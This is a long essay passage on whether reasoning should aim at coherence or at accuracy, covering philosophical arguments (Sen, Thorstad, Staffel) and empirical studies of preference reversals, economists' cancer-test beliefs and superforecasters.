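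Good reasoning might mean avoiding dominated choices. But the arguments against such choices show only that a person should act *as if* she had coherent credences, not which credences she should have. She could even decline to have precise credences, as long as she followed a rule that kept her choices from adding up to a guaranteed loss.

A winning method could also be one whose results approach the best possible in the long run. Gamblers who try several slot machines and keep returning to the ones that have paid best can have this guarantee, but only if they see the results and have as many tries as they need. Clifton and DiGiovanni work on reducing risks from advanced AI, and they can't observe many catastrophes, learn from them and try again.

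Perhaps we should instead reason in whatever way has worked so far. Someone whose gut feelings about people are usually right has some reason to trust them when she meets a stranger, but not when she picks shares. To judge whether a method will work in a new case, she needs a view about why it worked before and whether the same causes are present. She might defend that view by saying that her views about causes have also worked well in the past, but she would then need a reason to think they will work in this case too.

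Finally, people sometimes reject a theory of rationality because its advice seems obviously wrong. For example, they may say that a theory must be mistaken if it implies that we can't tell whether trying to do good does any good. Clifton and DiGiovanni reply that such reactions don't measure performance. If we judge actions by their consequences, we can't conclude that an action will have good consequences just because it seems right.

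They conclude that we also need principles that we accept for reasons other than their results. One candidate is the principle of indifference, by which we give equal credence to symmetrical possibilities, such as the six faces of an unfamiliar die, when we have no other information. Another is Occam's razor, by which we give more credence to simpler hypotheses. We can't justify Occam's razor by its past success. That record fits equally well with the hypothesis that it works until next Tuesday and then stops, and our main reason to dismiss that hypothesis is that it is more complicated.

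Some readers doubted that anyone really believes that winning settles everything. Clifton and DiGiovanni answered that people often appeal to what "performs best" as if the meaning were obvious, when it is hard to say what performing well means under uncertainty. This seems right, though it matters much more in some fields than others. A weather forecaster can check her forecasts every day, and a year of bad scores gives her good reason to change her method, even if that conclusion requires some assumption about the future. Someone estimating the effects of a policy over a thousand years will never find out whether she was right, so her estimate depends almost entirely on the principles she starts with.

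The argument also creates a new problem for anyone who hopes to base a single standard on shared goals. Stich's relativism comes from differences in what people value. If Clifton and DiGiovanni are right, two people could want the same things, have the same evidence, avoid every sure loss and still disagree, because one of them gives more weight to simplicity. A pluralist could say that both are reasoning well, but the argument does not rule out that one set of principles is correct for everybody. Clifton and DiGiovanni compare the choice of principles to ethics, where people can reflect on which principles they find most compelling without assuming that there is an independent truth about the matter. They prefer to suspend judgement when the principles don't settle a question, which often leaves them unable to say whether an action will do more good than harm in the long run.

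### Choosing a criterion of truth

Some people who came out of the rationalist community now call themselves metarationalists or postrationalists. Their central argument starts from the ancient problem of the criterion. We need a criterion of truth to tell which beliefs are true, but we can't tell whether we have the right criterion without already knowing that some beliefs are true. Metarationalists conclude that we can't choose a criterion on the basis of its truth, so we must choose one because it is useful for some purpose.

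Metarationalists put usefulness before truth. They agree that accurate beliefs are useful for most purposes, and they deny that all criteria are equally good. But they think it can be better to accept an idea because it makes a compelling story or gives people energy, if that helps create the world they want to live in.

Critics on LessWrong objected that we can't tell what is useful without knowing something about the world, just as Tess couldn't tell when overconfidence would help her without knowing what the contract was worth. Someone who misjudges what is useful may adopt more beliefs on the same mistaken grounds, and each will make usefulness harder to judge. The puzzle therefore arises for usefulness as well as truth. If certainty is the test, usefulness also fails it, because nobody can be completely certain which beliefs serve their purposes.

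The critics also pointed out that people constantly test their beliefs by making predictions and seeing whether they come true. A defender of metarationality replied with a story about a man who dances for rain and sees it rain on seven of the next ten days. He thinks the dance works, while a sceptic says it is the rainy season. They interpret the same weather differently because they start from different assumptions, and any further test will also need interpreting.

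The defender is right that evidence has to be interpreted. But one critic drew a useful distinction between whether a principle is true and whether we can prove it to everyone. Occam's razor may be a reliable guide to our world even if no argument for it would convince a mind that started without it. Any mind must start with some way of drawing conclusions, because premises and rules can't produce them on their own. It follows that people should be modest about their starting points, but not that they should choose them for their usefulness.

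Metarationalists have a better argument when they recommend temporarily adopting an unfamiliar way of seeing things. Someone who has always thought of her colleagues as rivals might spend a week assuming that they want to help her, and notice kind acts she used to overlook. She may not have much evidence for the assumption at first. But the exercise is worthwhile largely because it can show her where her old beliefs were wrong, and she could accept that reason without giving up truth as her standard.

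## Defences of less consistent reasoning in limited agents

People can want the truth and still have good reason not to insist on consistency, because they have limited time, memory and computing power. Defenders of less consistent reasoning make three different claims. Some say much apparent inconsistency disappears once we know what a person cares about. Others accept that the inconsistency is real but say nobody could get rid of all of it. The boldest say people could be more consistent, but only by reasoning in ways that would serve them worse.

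### The last apple

A dinner guest sees one apple left in the fruit basket. He would like it, but he takes nothing because it would be rude to take the last one. If there had been two, he would have taken one.

The guest breaks a common condition on choice called Property Alpha, which requires a person who chooses something from a large menu to choose it from any smaller menu that still includes it. He prefers an apple to nothing when the basket holds two apples, but prefers nothing when it holds only one. The example comes from the economist Amartya Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). Sen concludes that we can't tell whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig add in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* that the guest may be following a consistent rule, such as never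 taking the last item until everyone else has had one.

A defender of Property Alpha can reply that we have misdescribed the options. Taking the last apple is different from taking an apple and leaving one, so the guest never reversed a preference. Maurice could say the same about staying at home. In both cases, we then have to decide which differences between options count, and we can't do that for the guest without knowing that he cares about manners. So the reply defends Property Alpha only by conceding Sen's point. Dowding (2002) concedes it in *Revealed Preference and External Reference*, but denies that it conflicts with standard rational choice theory.

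Dowding seems to be right. Sen's argument shows that an observer needs to know the guest's values to *apply* the condition, not that the condition binds only people with certain values. Similarly, we need to know what "bank" means to tell whether two sentences about banks contradict each other, but whether they do is not a matter of taste. The argument also does little to defend Ravi, because he has told his friend what he believes, and the friend can see the conflict without knowing what Ravi values.

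People can also seem illogical because they have understood a question differently. Arkes and colleagues describe an experiment with the rule that anyone who works on the weekend gets a weekday off. Each of four cards represented an employee, with one side showing whether they had worked on the weekend and the other whether they had got a day off. Participants had to pick the cards that could reveal a violation. When they imagined being an employee, 75% correctly picked "worked on the weekend" and "did not get a day off". When they imagined being the employer, most picked "did not work on the weekend" and "did get a day off", which can't reveal a violation of the rule as written.

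Arkes and colleagues conclude that people were trying to avoid being cheated rather than to follow logic. But the employers may have taken the rule to mean that *only* people who work on the weekend get a day off, in which case the cards they picked were logically correct.

### A hungry animal in winter

Arkes and colleagues think that some inconsistent choices also help animals survive. They describe a model by the biologist Alasdair Houston and his colleagues, in which an animal uses one unit of energy in each period, can store up to 40 units and starves if it runs out. It can look for food in these patches:

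| Patch | Chance of finding two units of food | Chance that a predator kills it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 |
| B | 55% | 1 in 100,000 |
| C | 75% | 1 in 100,000 |

If the animal has between 15 and 38 units stored, its best choices form a cycle: B over A, C over B, and A over C.

C beats B because it has more food and is no more dangerous. The other two choices make sense if the animal will face the same pair of patches again later. If it has only A and B, it can't recover quickly once food runs low, so it should visit B while it is still well fed. If it has A and C, it can stay safely on A and move to C when its reserves get low. With 15 units in reserve and no limit on storage, its chance of ever starving would be (0.45/0.55)^15, or about 5%, if it relied on B from then on, and (0.25/0.75)^15, or about 1 in 14 million, if it relied on C.

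Arkes and colleagues conclude that transitivity can't be a universal standard, because an animal that followed it would be more likely to die. But this follows only if we describe the options as A, B and C and leave out what the animal can do next. "A, with C to fall back on" is a better option than "A, with B to fall back on". Once we distinguish these options, the animal's preferences are transitive, because it always prefers whatever gives it the best chance of surviving.

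*Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) describes similar cases, in which the options available now are a clue to what food will be available soon. An online post, *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives*, points out that an extra option can then change an animal's preferences because its presence carries information. A biologist who watched only the choices might therefore call the animal irrational, even though it is rational by the standards of ordinary decision theory.

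### Too many beliefs to check

Some inconsistency is real, and people are often unaware of it. Arkes and colleagues imagine someone who knows 150 people and has 20 beliefs about each, which makes 3,000 beliefs and 3,000 × 2,999 / 2 = 4,498,500 pairs. At one second per pair and eight hours a day, she would need about 156 days to check them all.

This would be tedious but possible. But checking pairs isn't enough. The man who overcooked the eggs had three beliefs that could not all be true, although any two of them could. To be sure that a whole set is consistent, we have to find a way for all its beliefs to be true together. The obvious method is to break the beliefs down into simple claims and check every combination of true and false. Twenty simple claims have about a million combinations, and each further claim doubles the number. With 100 claims, a computer that checked a billion combinations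 a second could need about 40 trillion years.

Better methods skip most of the combinations and often work well in practice, but no known method is fast in every case. Arkes and colleagues note that checking large networks of probabilistic beliefs is also intractable, even when the check is only approximate.

A limited agent could check only the beliefs relevant to what she is doing. Arkes and colleagues object that she would first have to go through all her beliefs to find the relevant ones. This seems too pessimistic, because memory does some of the sorting automatically. Thinking about income tax brings to mind other beliefs about tax, and few about penguins. But she will miss conflicts between beliefs she never thinks about together.

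If nobody can avoid every inconsistency, that excuses only the conflicts people can't reasonably find. Ravi's friend has already found the conflict between Ravi's two beliefs, and Ravi could resolve it by suspending judgement on one of them.

Others deny that a standard must be achievable. Carr, in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, points to people with a delusion that one of their own limbs belongs to somebody else. They can't believe otherwise, at least in the ordinary sense, but they are a clear example of irrationality. Carr argues that what a person ought to do depends on which of her circumstances we treat as fixed. Suppose Kerry's library books are due at six o'clock, and at 5:40 she is still an hour away. She ought to return them by six. It is also true that, given where she is, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Similarly, on this view, a person ought to be fully consistent,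 but it is also true that, given her limits, she ought to do something less.

Carr thinks the ideal standard is more fundamental because no particular set of limits is the right one to hold fixed. We could ask what someone can do this evening, after a year of training, or with a computer. This explains well how an impossible standard could apply to people, but they also need to know what to do when they can't meet it.

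Arkes and colleagues also argue that conflicting goals can make coherence impossible. A Virginia doctor discussed the benefits and harms of prostate cancer screening with a patient, who declined the test. The patient later developed an incurable cancer, and the doctor's residency programme had to pay $1 million. After that, the doctor recommended the test to every man to avoid being sued, although there was no evidence that it saved lives. He couldn't both do the best for his patients and protect himself, but that doesn't make his preferences incoherent. He could have ranked every combination of good medicine and legal risk without contradiction and still disliked all the combinations available to him.

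### Buying a car

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* that telling people with limits to be as coherent as possible can be bad advice, because the most coherent methods they can use are often not the best ones. He gives the example of someone choosing among three cars.

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
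| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

One method is to buy the cheapest car and compare safety only if prices are equal. This always gives transitive choices, but it is silly, because the buyer would give up three safety stars to save a dollar. A better rule is to compare prices first and, if they differ by less than $1,000, compare safety, ignoring differences of up to one star.

With this rule, she chooses A over B because the $400 difference is too small to count and A is 1.5 stars safer. She chooses B over C for the same reason, since they differ by only $800. But A costs $1,200 more than C, so she chooses C over A, which makes her choices circular.

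Whether her rule is better than the cheapest-car rule depends on how much she values safety. Suppose that, on reflection, she would pay $600 for each extra star. Then A is the best of the three cars and C is the worst, so the cheapest-car rule picks the wrong car from every pair, while her rule picks the right one from two of the three pairs. If a star were worth only $200 to her, C would be the best car and A the worst. The cheapest-car rule would then be right for all three pairs, and hers for only one.

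If her values are coherent, at least one choice in any circle must be a mistake, and in the $600 case the mistake is choosing C over A. So the incoherence is a side effect of a rule that helps her elsewhere, and doesn't itself help her.

If all three cars were for sale, her rule would lead her to reject A because C is much cheaper, then reject C because B is much safer, and buy B. If someone else then bought C, she would want A instead of B. That breaks Property Alpha, and we can't explain it away as we did with the guest, because she doesn't care about C the way the guest cares about manners.

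With two features and three cars, she should price each star at $600 and do the sum, which would make her choices both coherent and right. But Thorstad argues that limited agents often can't consider everything that matters, and with thirty features and two hundred cars she would need a shortcut.

The same thing happens with beliefs. Suppose someone has to judge which of two cities is larger by looking at clues such as whether a city has an airport, starting with the most reliable. A simple method called "take the best" stops at the first clue that favours either city. A more cautious method keeps going until one city is two clues ahead. Here is Thorstad's example, in which a higher score suggests a larger city:

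| Clue | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The cautious method ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A, which can't all be true. It ranks C above A because it stops after C wins the first two clues, before it reaches the three that favour A. "Take the best" avoids this cycle by ranking C first, B second and A last, although A wins three of the five clues against each of the others.

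Thorstad gives indirect evidence that the cautious method is accurate but doesn't measure its accuracy. If the required lead is large, the method amounts to counting all the clues, which often works about as well as standard statistical methods.

### Where the trade-off comes from

Thorstad thinks coherence and accuracy can conflict for two general reasons. One is that people do better with several methods than with one, because no simple method works everywhere, but two methods can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a shopper carefully compares two cereals, picks the muesli, and then keeps buying it out of habit. The muesli boxes gradually get smaller and their price goes up. One week she compares the cereals again and switches to granola, although neither cereal has changed since the week before. If she had always bought the better-tasting cereal, she would never have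 switched, and she would still be buying what is now the worse product.

Thorstad counts her last two choices as incoherent because neither her tastes nor the facts about the cereals changed between them. He also gives a version about belief, in which she shops for her Aunt Edna. Last week she judged that Edna would prefer the muesli, but this week she judges that Edna would prefer the granola, though she thinks nothing relevant has changed.

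This example is less convincing than the one about the three cars. When the shopper thinks again, she can conclude that she was wrong last week, and then she no longer has both beliefs. The car buyer could make all her choices in one afternoon without changing her mind.

The other reason is that complex thinking has to be selective. Someone who can use a lot of information can't use all of it every time, so she may consider a fact in one comparison and ignore it in the next. The car buyer looks at safety when prices are close but not when they are far apart. People also have to ration effort, so the shopper doesn't compare cereals every week. Simpler creatures have fewer chances to contradict themselves. According to Thorstad, people often observe that other animals are more coherent than humans, and nobody has found credible evidence of incoherence in plants.

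### Moving toward coherence

The philosopher Julia Staffel argues, by contrast, that people who can't be fully coherent still have good reason to get closer. Her main result, as Konek summarises it in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, is that there is always some way of moving incoherent credences toward coherence that is guaranteed to make them more accurate and to reduce how much a bookmaker could win from them.

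Suppose a critic is predicting which of three novels will win a prize. She considers each novel separately and assigns credences of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 1.3. The nearest coherent credences by squared distance are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The table shows her total squared error for each result, and the average if the novels' real chances are 70%, 20% and 10%. It also includes a critic who has read none of the novels and gives each a credence of one third.

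| Credences | First novel wins | Second wins | Third wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.17 | 1.17 | 1.37 | 0.49 |
| 0.75, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.148 | 1.148 | 1.348 | 0.468 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.14 | 1.14 | 1.34 | 0.46 |
| A third each | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Moving all the way to the nearest coherent credences reduces her error by 0.03, whichever novel wins. Moving only halfway reduces it by 0.0225, three quarters as much. Moving halfway also reduces her exposure to a Dutch book, because she would then pay $1.15 instead of $1.30 for three tickets, only one of which will pay her $1.

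In *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, De Bona and Staffel (2017) prove that moves of this kind always improve accuracy, on suitable measures of accuracy and incoherence. They don't claim this for every reduction in incoherence. The critic could also become coherent by giving each novel a credence of one third, but that would make her average error much larger. In *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, Hess and Levine (2024) describe how to find the nearest coherent credences and use the same idea to combine forecasts from several experts.

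Staffel and Thorstad can both be right, because Staffel's results compare finished sets of credences, however they were reached, while Thorstad compares methods for reaching them. The first three rows of the table support Staffel, because the critic gains by correcting the credences she already has. The first and last rows support Thorstad, because she does better by reading each novel separately, which leaves her incoherent, than by giving every novel a credence of one third, which would keep her perfectly coherent.

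The best method is to read the novels and then correct the total. Here the correction takes a few seconds, so she has no excuse for skipping it. The trade-off matters when correction takes a lot of work. If she had credences in hundreds of connected claims, finding the nearest coherent set could take time better spent reading another novel. Thorstad is open to the compromise of choosing a good method first and then applying it as coherently as possible, though he doubts that coherence should have complete priority even then.

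Ranking people by their incoherence can also make luck affect who counts as more rational. Babic, in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, describes two people with incoherent credences about a coin's bias. They toss it once and both update on the result by the standard Bayesian rule. If it lands heads, the person who was more coherent remains so, but if it lands tails, she becomes the less coherent of the two. It seems unfair to call her less rational because of a coin toss that neither of them controlled. One could answer that she shouldn't have updated that way. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, note that the standard rule isn't defined for people who start out incoherent, and propose a condition on updating plans that also covers them. Babic's example doesn't count against the advice to correct a mistake when one finds it, and Babic accepts that doing so reduces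 losses to a bookmaker.

Thorstad thinks defenders of coherence have three ways to respond to his argument. They could say that structural rationality requires maximal coherence, while admitting that people often ought to do something else. They could insist that people ought to be as coherent as possible whatever the consequences, but then Kolodny's question about why anyone should be coherent becomes much harder to answer. Or they could treat coherence as one consideration among several, and explain how much accuracy people should give up for it. The last option is difficult if coherence matters only because it helps accuracy, since giving up accuracy for it would then make no sense.

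### Fitting the method to the environment

Arkes and colleagues defend *ecological rationality*, the view that a way of thinking is rational to the extent that it suits the environment where someone uses it. They prefer this starting point to coherence. To apply the view, a researcher identifies a person's goal and the methods available to that person, studies the structure of the environment, and works out when each method is likely to achieve the goal better than the others.

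For example, "take the best" ignores most of the clues, but this need not change the answer. Suppose the clues deserve weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The last three add up to 7/8, so they can never outweigh the first, and stopping there gives the same answer as weighing everything. Arkes and colleagues cite a study of 51 data sets in which this condition, or one of two others with the same effect, held in 90% to 97% of comparisons. If that is typical, simple rules are often excellent, but it also weakens Thorstad's case that people gain much accuracy by using more complicated and less coherent rules.

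On this view, coherence is valuable where it helps someone reach a goal. Male fish of one species watch their rivals fight, and if A beats B and B beats C, they infer that A would beat C. A fish that couldn't do this might attack the strongest male in the group and get badly hurt. Arkes and colleagues would say that transitivity matters to these fish because it helps them avoid fights they would lose.

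Schurz and Hertwig (2019), in *Cognitive Success*, suggest judging a method by how well it works where it applies and by how widely it applies. Someone who has memorised the populations of ten cities is always right about those ten, but a rougher rule that works for any city may be more useful. They think we should justify standards of reasoning by this kind of success rather than by intuition, because intuitions can support opposite rules equally well. For example, someone who expects the future to be unlike the past can argue that this policy has always failed and so, by her own rule, will succeed next time.

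But judging methods by success still requires other principles. A method that worked in 51 data sets will help with the next one only if the next one is similar, which is the problem Clifton and DiGiovanni raised about winning. Researchers also have to be consistent when they compare methods. If they concluded that "take the best" was both more and less accurate than its rival, nobody could use their results to choose between the two.

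## Evidence on what inconsistency costs people

Arkes and colleagues think coherence is worth having only where it helps people reach their goals, which makes it important to know how often incoherent people end up worse off. Psychologists have documented incoherent choices for half a century, but very few have measured how much these choices harm people.

### Looking for a money pump

Arkes and colleagues searched for research on money pumps and transitivity and found 107 articles. None described anyone repeatedly exploiting a real person's circular preferences.

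In a preference reversal, people choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. In a well-known example, one bet gives 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. The other gives 11 chances in 36 of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. Both are worth about $3.85 on average. Many people would rather play the safer bet but ask a higher price for the riskier one. Suppose a woman prices the safer bet at $3 and the riskier one at $5. A trader can sell her the riskier bet for $5, swap it for the safer one, which she prefers, and buy that back for $3. She then has no bet and $2 less than she started with.

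Of 1,036 articles on the subject, only four tested whether people lost money in this way. In *Rationality spillovers* (Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, 2003), 33% of people's choices were preference reversals at first. The rate halved after three rounds of exploitation and was below 5% after nine. In a second study, all but two of 54 participants had stopped reversing their preferences after three rounds. In a third, one group's reversals fell from 55 to one after three trades. In the fourth, people reversed their preferences as often as before, but the average loss from each reversal fell by 39%.

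Searches on other kinds of incoherence turned up even less. Arkes and colleagues found 200 publications on Property Alpha, the condition that the polite dinner guest broke, but none measured whether breaking it left people worse off. They also asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for examples of incoherence making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. The researchers suggested ten studies, and only one seemed relevant. Its participants had placed hypothetical bets that violated the rule that the probability of two events both happening can't exceed the probability of either one.

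Arkes and colleagues warn that the lack of evidence of costs does not show that inconsistency has none. Many researchers may have thought the costs too obvious to need testing, and others may have tested for them, found nothing and not published. The first explanation seems to cover most of the articles on reversals. A thousand papers on how fast people drive would not show that speeding is safe if only four of them tracked accidents. In the four studies that did test for costs, people who reversed their preferences were open to real losses until they changed their behaviour.

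The searches may also have missed cases where one person's inconsistency harms someone else. Arkes and colleagues describe an experiment in which 27 legal professionals and 127 law students read realistic files on rape cases with DNA evidence. When the files gave the evidence as conditional probabilities, 45% of the professionals and 55% of the students found the defendant guilty. When the files gave the same information as numbers of people, 32% and 33% did. If jurors in real trials respond the same way, an expert's choice of wording could send a defendant to prison, and the jurors would lose nothing by being inconsistent.

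### Why people stop

Fast learning might suggest that incoherence is harmless, since people drop it once it starts to hurt them. It could also suggest that people see their own reversals as mistakes once someone shows them the consequences.

Cherry and colleagues provide some support for the second reading. Their participants also reversed their preferences less in a separate setting where nobody was exploiting them, even when the choices were hypothetical. They mostly did this by lowering their stated prices, which suggests they thought they had been asking too much for the riskier bets.

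However, people can carry a useful habit into situations where it has no use. A child who has burned her hand may avoid even a cold stove without valuing stove avoidance for its own sake. Cherry's participants may likewise have learned only that high prices are dangerous. The experiments therefore support coherence as a sensible policy for anyone who might meet a clever trader, but they don't show that the participants came to care about coherence itself.

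People also learned quickly because the experimenters made their mistakes expensive and obvious. In ordinary life, few people meet a trader who exploits every reversal. Arkes and colleagues report one auction experiment in which reversals became much rarer over five rounds without such a trader. They also report an experiment with real money in which reversals did not become rarer over six rounds. People make many important decisions, such as whether to have an operation, only once or twice, so they may never find out if incoherence led them to a bad choice.

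### Economists and a cancer test

Incoherence might also do harm if it tends to accompany false beliefs. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), in *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, looked for such a link among attendees at the annual meeting of the American Economic Association. Their interviewer asked men who looked 40 or older about prostate cancer and the PSA test, a blood test that screens for it. Of the 133 participants, 123 were economists.

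To measure consistency, the interviewer told each man that 5% of men in their fifties without symptoms test positive and that 2.5% have the cancer. The interviewer then asked him to estimate how likely a man with a positive test is to have cancer, and how likely a man with cancer is to test positive. Among 1,000 such men, 50 would test positive and 25 would have cancer. If 17 men had both a positive test and cancer, the answers would be 17/50 = 34% and 17/25 = 68%, which are the published figures. The second answer must be twice the first, however many men have both. A man who answered 5% and 10% would be consistent but badly wrong about the test. The researchers scored each man's inconsistency by how far the ratio of his first answer to his second was from one half.

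They measured accuracy with different questions, about how likely an American man is to be diagnosed with prostate cancer in his lifetime and how likely he is to die of it. The published figures were 17.7% and 2.8%.

Among the 125 men in the analysis, the correlation between inconsistency and inaccuracy was −0.04, so the inconsistent men were no less accurate than the others. The 24 perfectly consistent men had an average error score of 1.26, compared with 0.90 for everyone else, though this difference could be due to chance. The two least accurate men in the whole survey were perfectly consistent.

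Inconsistency also didn't predict whether a man had taken the PSA test, but the men's beliefs about cancer had little to do with that decision. Only about a third said they had weighed the pros and cons, and their doctors' advice mattered much more. A man who does what his doctor suggests won't suffer much from inconsistent beliefs about the test, at least when deciding whether to take it.

Given its size, the survey had a 97% chance of detecting a true correlation of one third, but only about a 60% chance of detecting one of 0.2 and a 20% chance of detecting one of 0.1, so it can't rule out a weak link. The sample was also unusual, since nearly all these men had professional training in statistics. And the survey compared how well they applied one rule of probability with whether they knew two medical facts. Someone can work out that one percentage must be double another without having read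 about deaths from prostate cancer.

### Impatient and consistent

Berg, Eckel and Johnson (2010) report in *Inconsistency Pays?* that inconsistent people can do better than consistent ones. They had 881 people in Canada make 40 choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones, and 32 choices involving risk. For example, a participant might choose between $65 today and $130 in a year, and then between $65 in a year and $130 in two years. Waiting an extra year doubles the money in both cases, so someone whose preferences are consistent over time should wait in both cases or in neither.

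By this kind of test, 758 participants were inconsistent at least once, and their choices were worth $213 more on average than those of the consistent participants. People who violated expected utility theory did $112 better than those who didn't. These differences are large, since only $1,159 separated the best result from the worst. But they are based on the calculated value of choices in a laboratory, with future payments discounted at 5% a year, so they don't show that inconsistent people have higher wages.

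We can see how inconsistency might appear to pay by applying the same discount rate to the two choices above.

| Participant | First choice | Second choice | Total value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always impatient | $65 today | $65 in one year | $127 |
| Inconsistent | $65 today | $130 in two years | $183 |
| Always patient | $130 in one year | $130 in two years | $242 |

The inconsistent participant does better than the consistently impatient one but worse than the consistently patient one. She benefits from being patient half the time, not from changing her mind. The data fit this explanation. The researchers compared choices about payments in the coming month with the same choices a year ahead. Among participants who chose consistently, 36% always took the earlier payment and only 23% always waited. Among those who answered differently in the two cases, 43% always waited when the payments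 were a year away.

Berg and colleagues acknowledge that most consistent participants did badly because they were consistently impatient or afraid of risk. Controlling for risk, income and success in school hardly reduced the time-inconsistent participants' advantage, but none of those controls measures patience. Patience doesn't obviously explain why these participants also had a much smaller advantage, about $14, on the risky choices.

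The inconsistent participant also keeps her advantage only if she can't choose again. After the first year, her second choice will be between $65 immediately and $130 in a year, and she has already shown that she would take the $65. She would end up no better off than the impatient participant.

Choices about money may not be a good test of inconsistency over time. In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) found very little inconsistency when people chose between payments, but considerably more when they scheduled work. People who put off work may suffer in ways that a study of payments would miss.

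### Accurate forecasters

Research on forecasting makes coherence look more useful. Over four years, a US intelligence research agency sponsored tournaments in which thousands of people predicted world events. Each year the organisers named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters". Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, tested whether superforecasters were also more coherent than university students and ordinary tournament forecasters.

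In one of their two surveys, 67 superforecasters, 90 ordinary forecasters and 186 students answered five problems that required Bayes' rule. In the HIV problem, for example, all 10 infected people in a group of 1,000 test positive, but so do 40 people who aren't infected. Someone with a positive test therefore has a 10/50, or 20%, chance of being infected. The table shows how many people came within one percentage point of the right answer.

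| Problem | Superforecasters | Ordinary forecasters | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV test | 78% | 49% | 44% |
| Two jars of cookies | 55% | 28% | 28% |
| Cracked engine parts | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Breast cancer test | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Die and two urns | 34% | 13% | 5% |

Superforecasters who got a problem wrong were generally about as far off as other people who got it wrong. They did better overall because more of them knew the rule or thought to use it.

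The other survey included 173 superforecasters, 75 ordinary forecasters and 92 students. In one question, 71% of the superforecasters correctly declined a medical test that could not change the treatment, compared with 63% of the ordinary forecasters and 38% of the students. In another, where people had to choose the evidence that would best distinguish two hypotheses, the differences between the groups could have been due to chance.

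Mellers and colleagues also combined each person's results into a single score, which correlated with being a superforecaster at 0.46 in one survey and 0.60 in the other. These correlations are strong, but besides coherence, the score also measured how precisely people interpreted phrases such as "likely" and how sharply they distinguished "almost certain" from "almost impossible". Comparing the top 2% with everyone else also tends to produce larger correlations than a study of ordinary people would.

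*Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) introduces the Coherence Forecasting Scale, a questionnaire that tests whether people can apply rules of probability, such as the rule that an event can't be more likely to happen by June than by December of the same year. In three forecasting tournaments with rewards for accuracy, people with higher scores made more accurate forecasts. The scale predicted accuracy better than any other personal or demographic characteristic the researchers measured.

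Coherence can therefore help an organisation decide whose forecasts to trust. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) asked forecasters for extra, related probabilities and used them to adjust each person's forecasts. They then gave more weight to people whose answers had been more coherent. In two studies, the resulting group forecasts were up to 30% better than a simple average.

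Coherence weighting adjusts people's judgments to make them coherent and gives more weight to people whose original judgments were more coherent. In *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*, Fan, Budescu and colleagues (2019) found that the adjustment always improved accuracy. The benefit of the weighting varied with the method, and it was greater for the questions used to set the weights than for unrelated ones.

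The first of these results follows partly from mathematics, since moving to the nearest coherent credences reduces total squared error whatever happens. But the move can still increase the error of a single forecast. If Ravi lowers his credences in rain and no rain from 0.6 each to 0.5 each, and it rains, his total error falls, but his squared error about rain rises from 0.16 to 0.25. An organisation that only wants to know whether it will rain has to test whether such corrections help.

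### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure coherence and accuracy. Perfectly accurate probabilities are always coherent, so researchers who measure both from the same answers will tend to find a link even if people's guesses differ only in their amount of random error. The survey of economists avoided this problem by using separate questions, but this meant comparing quite different kinds of knowledge.

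Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, found a better way to separate coherence from accuracy. They asked 45 people who had never played poker, 37 occasional players and 186 experts how often various three-card combinations would appear in 1,000 deals. The participants also answered equivalent questions about coloured balls. Each set of questions covered every possibility once, so coherent answers had to add up to 1,000. The researchers compared the coherence of a person's answers in one set with their accuracy in another.

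This gave 30 correlations for each group. The number that were positive and statistically significant was 25 among the novices, 16 among the occasional players and 27 among the experts. None was significantly negative. Experience of poker and knowledge of common gambling fallacies explained almost none of the link.

Zhu and colleagues explain the link between accuracy and consistency with a model in which people estimate a probability by thinking of examples. Someone who thinks of only three deals, one of them with a pair, might judge that a pair comes up a third of the time, and then think of three different deals for the next question. If she thinks of more examples, her answers become less erratic, so they are closer to the truth and more likely to be consistent with one another. According to the model, the link exists in general but is too weak in some tasks for earlier studies to have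 detected it.

If this is right, coherence and accuracy go together because they share a cause, not because one produces the other. General ability could be another shared cause. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) found that intelligence consistently predicts accuracy in a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Mellers and colleagues cite a study of students in which intelligence had an average correlation of 0.17 with accuracy and 0.28 with coherence. If intelligence, as that study measured it, were the only link between coherence and accuracy, we would expect a very weak correlation between them, about 0.17 × 0.28 = 0.05. But superforecasters were also more motivated and worked in teams that shared information, and either of these could have made them both more coherent and more accurate.

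Researchers could test whether coherence itself makes people more accurate by teaching it to a randomly chosen half of a group and comparing the two halves' later forecasts. The studies that compare people with one another don't do this. Adjusting forecasts to make them coherent comes closer to such a test, because it changes nothing else about the forecaster. Giving coherent people's forecasts more weight treats coherence as a sign of who is likely to know more, which can be useful even if coherence itself doesn't improve accuracy. Similarly, a manager might reasonably hire the applicant whose letter has no spelling mistakes, although correcting the other letters would not have made their writers better at the job.

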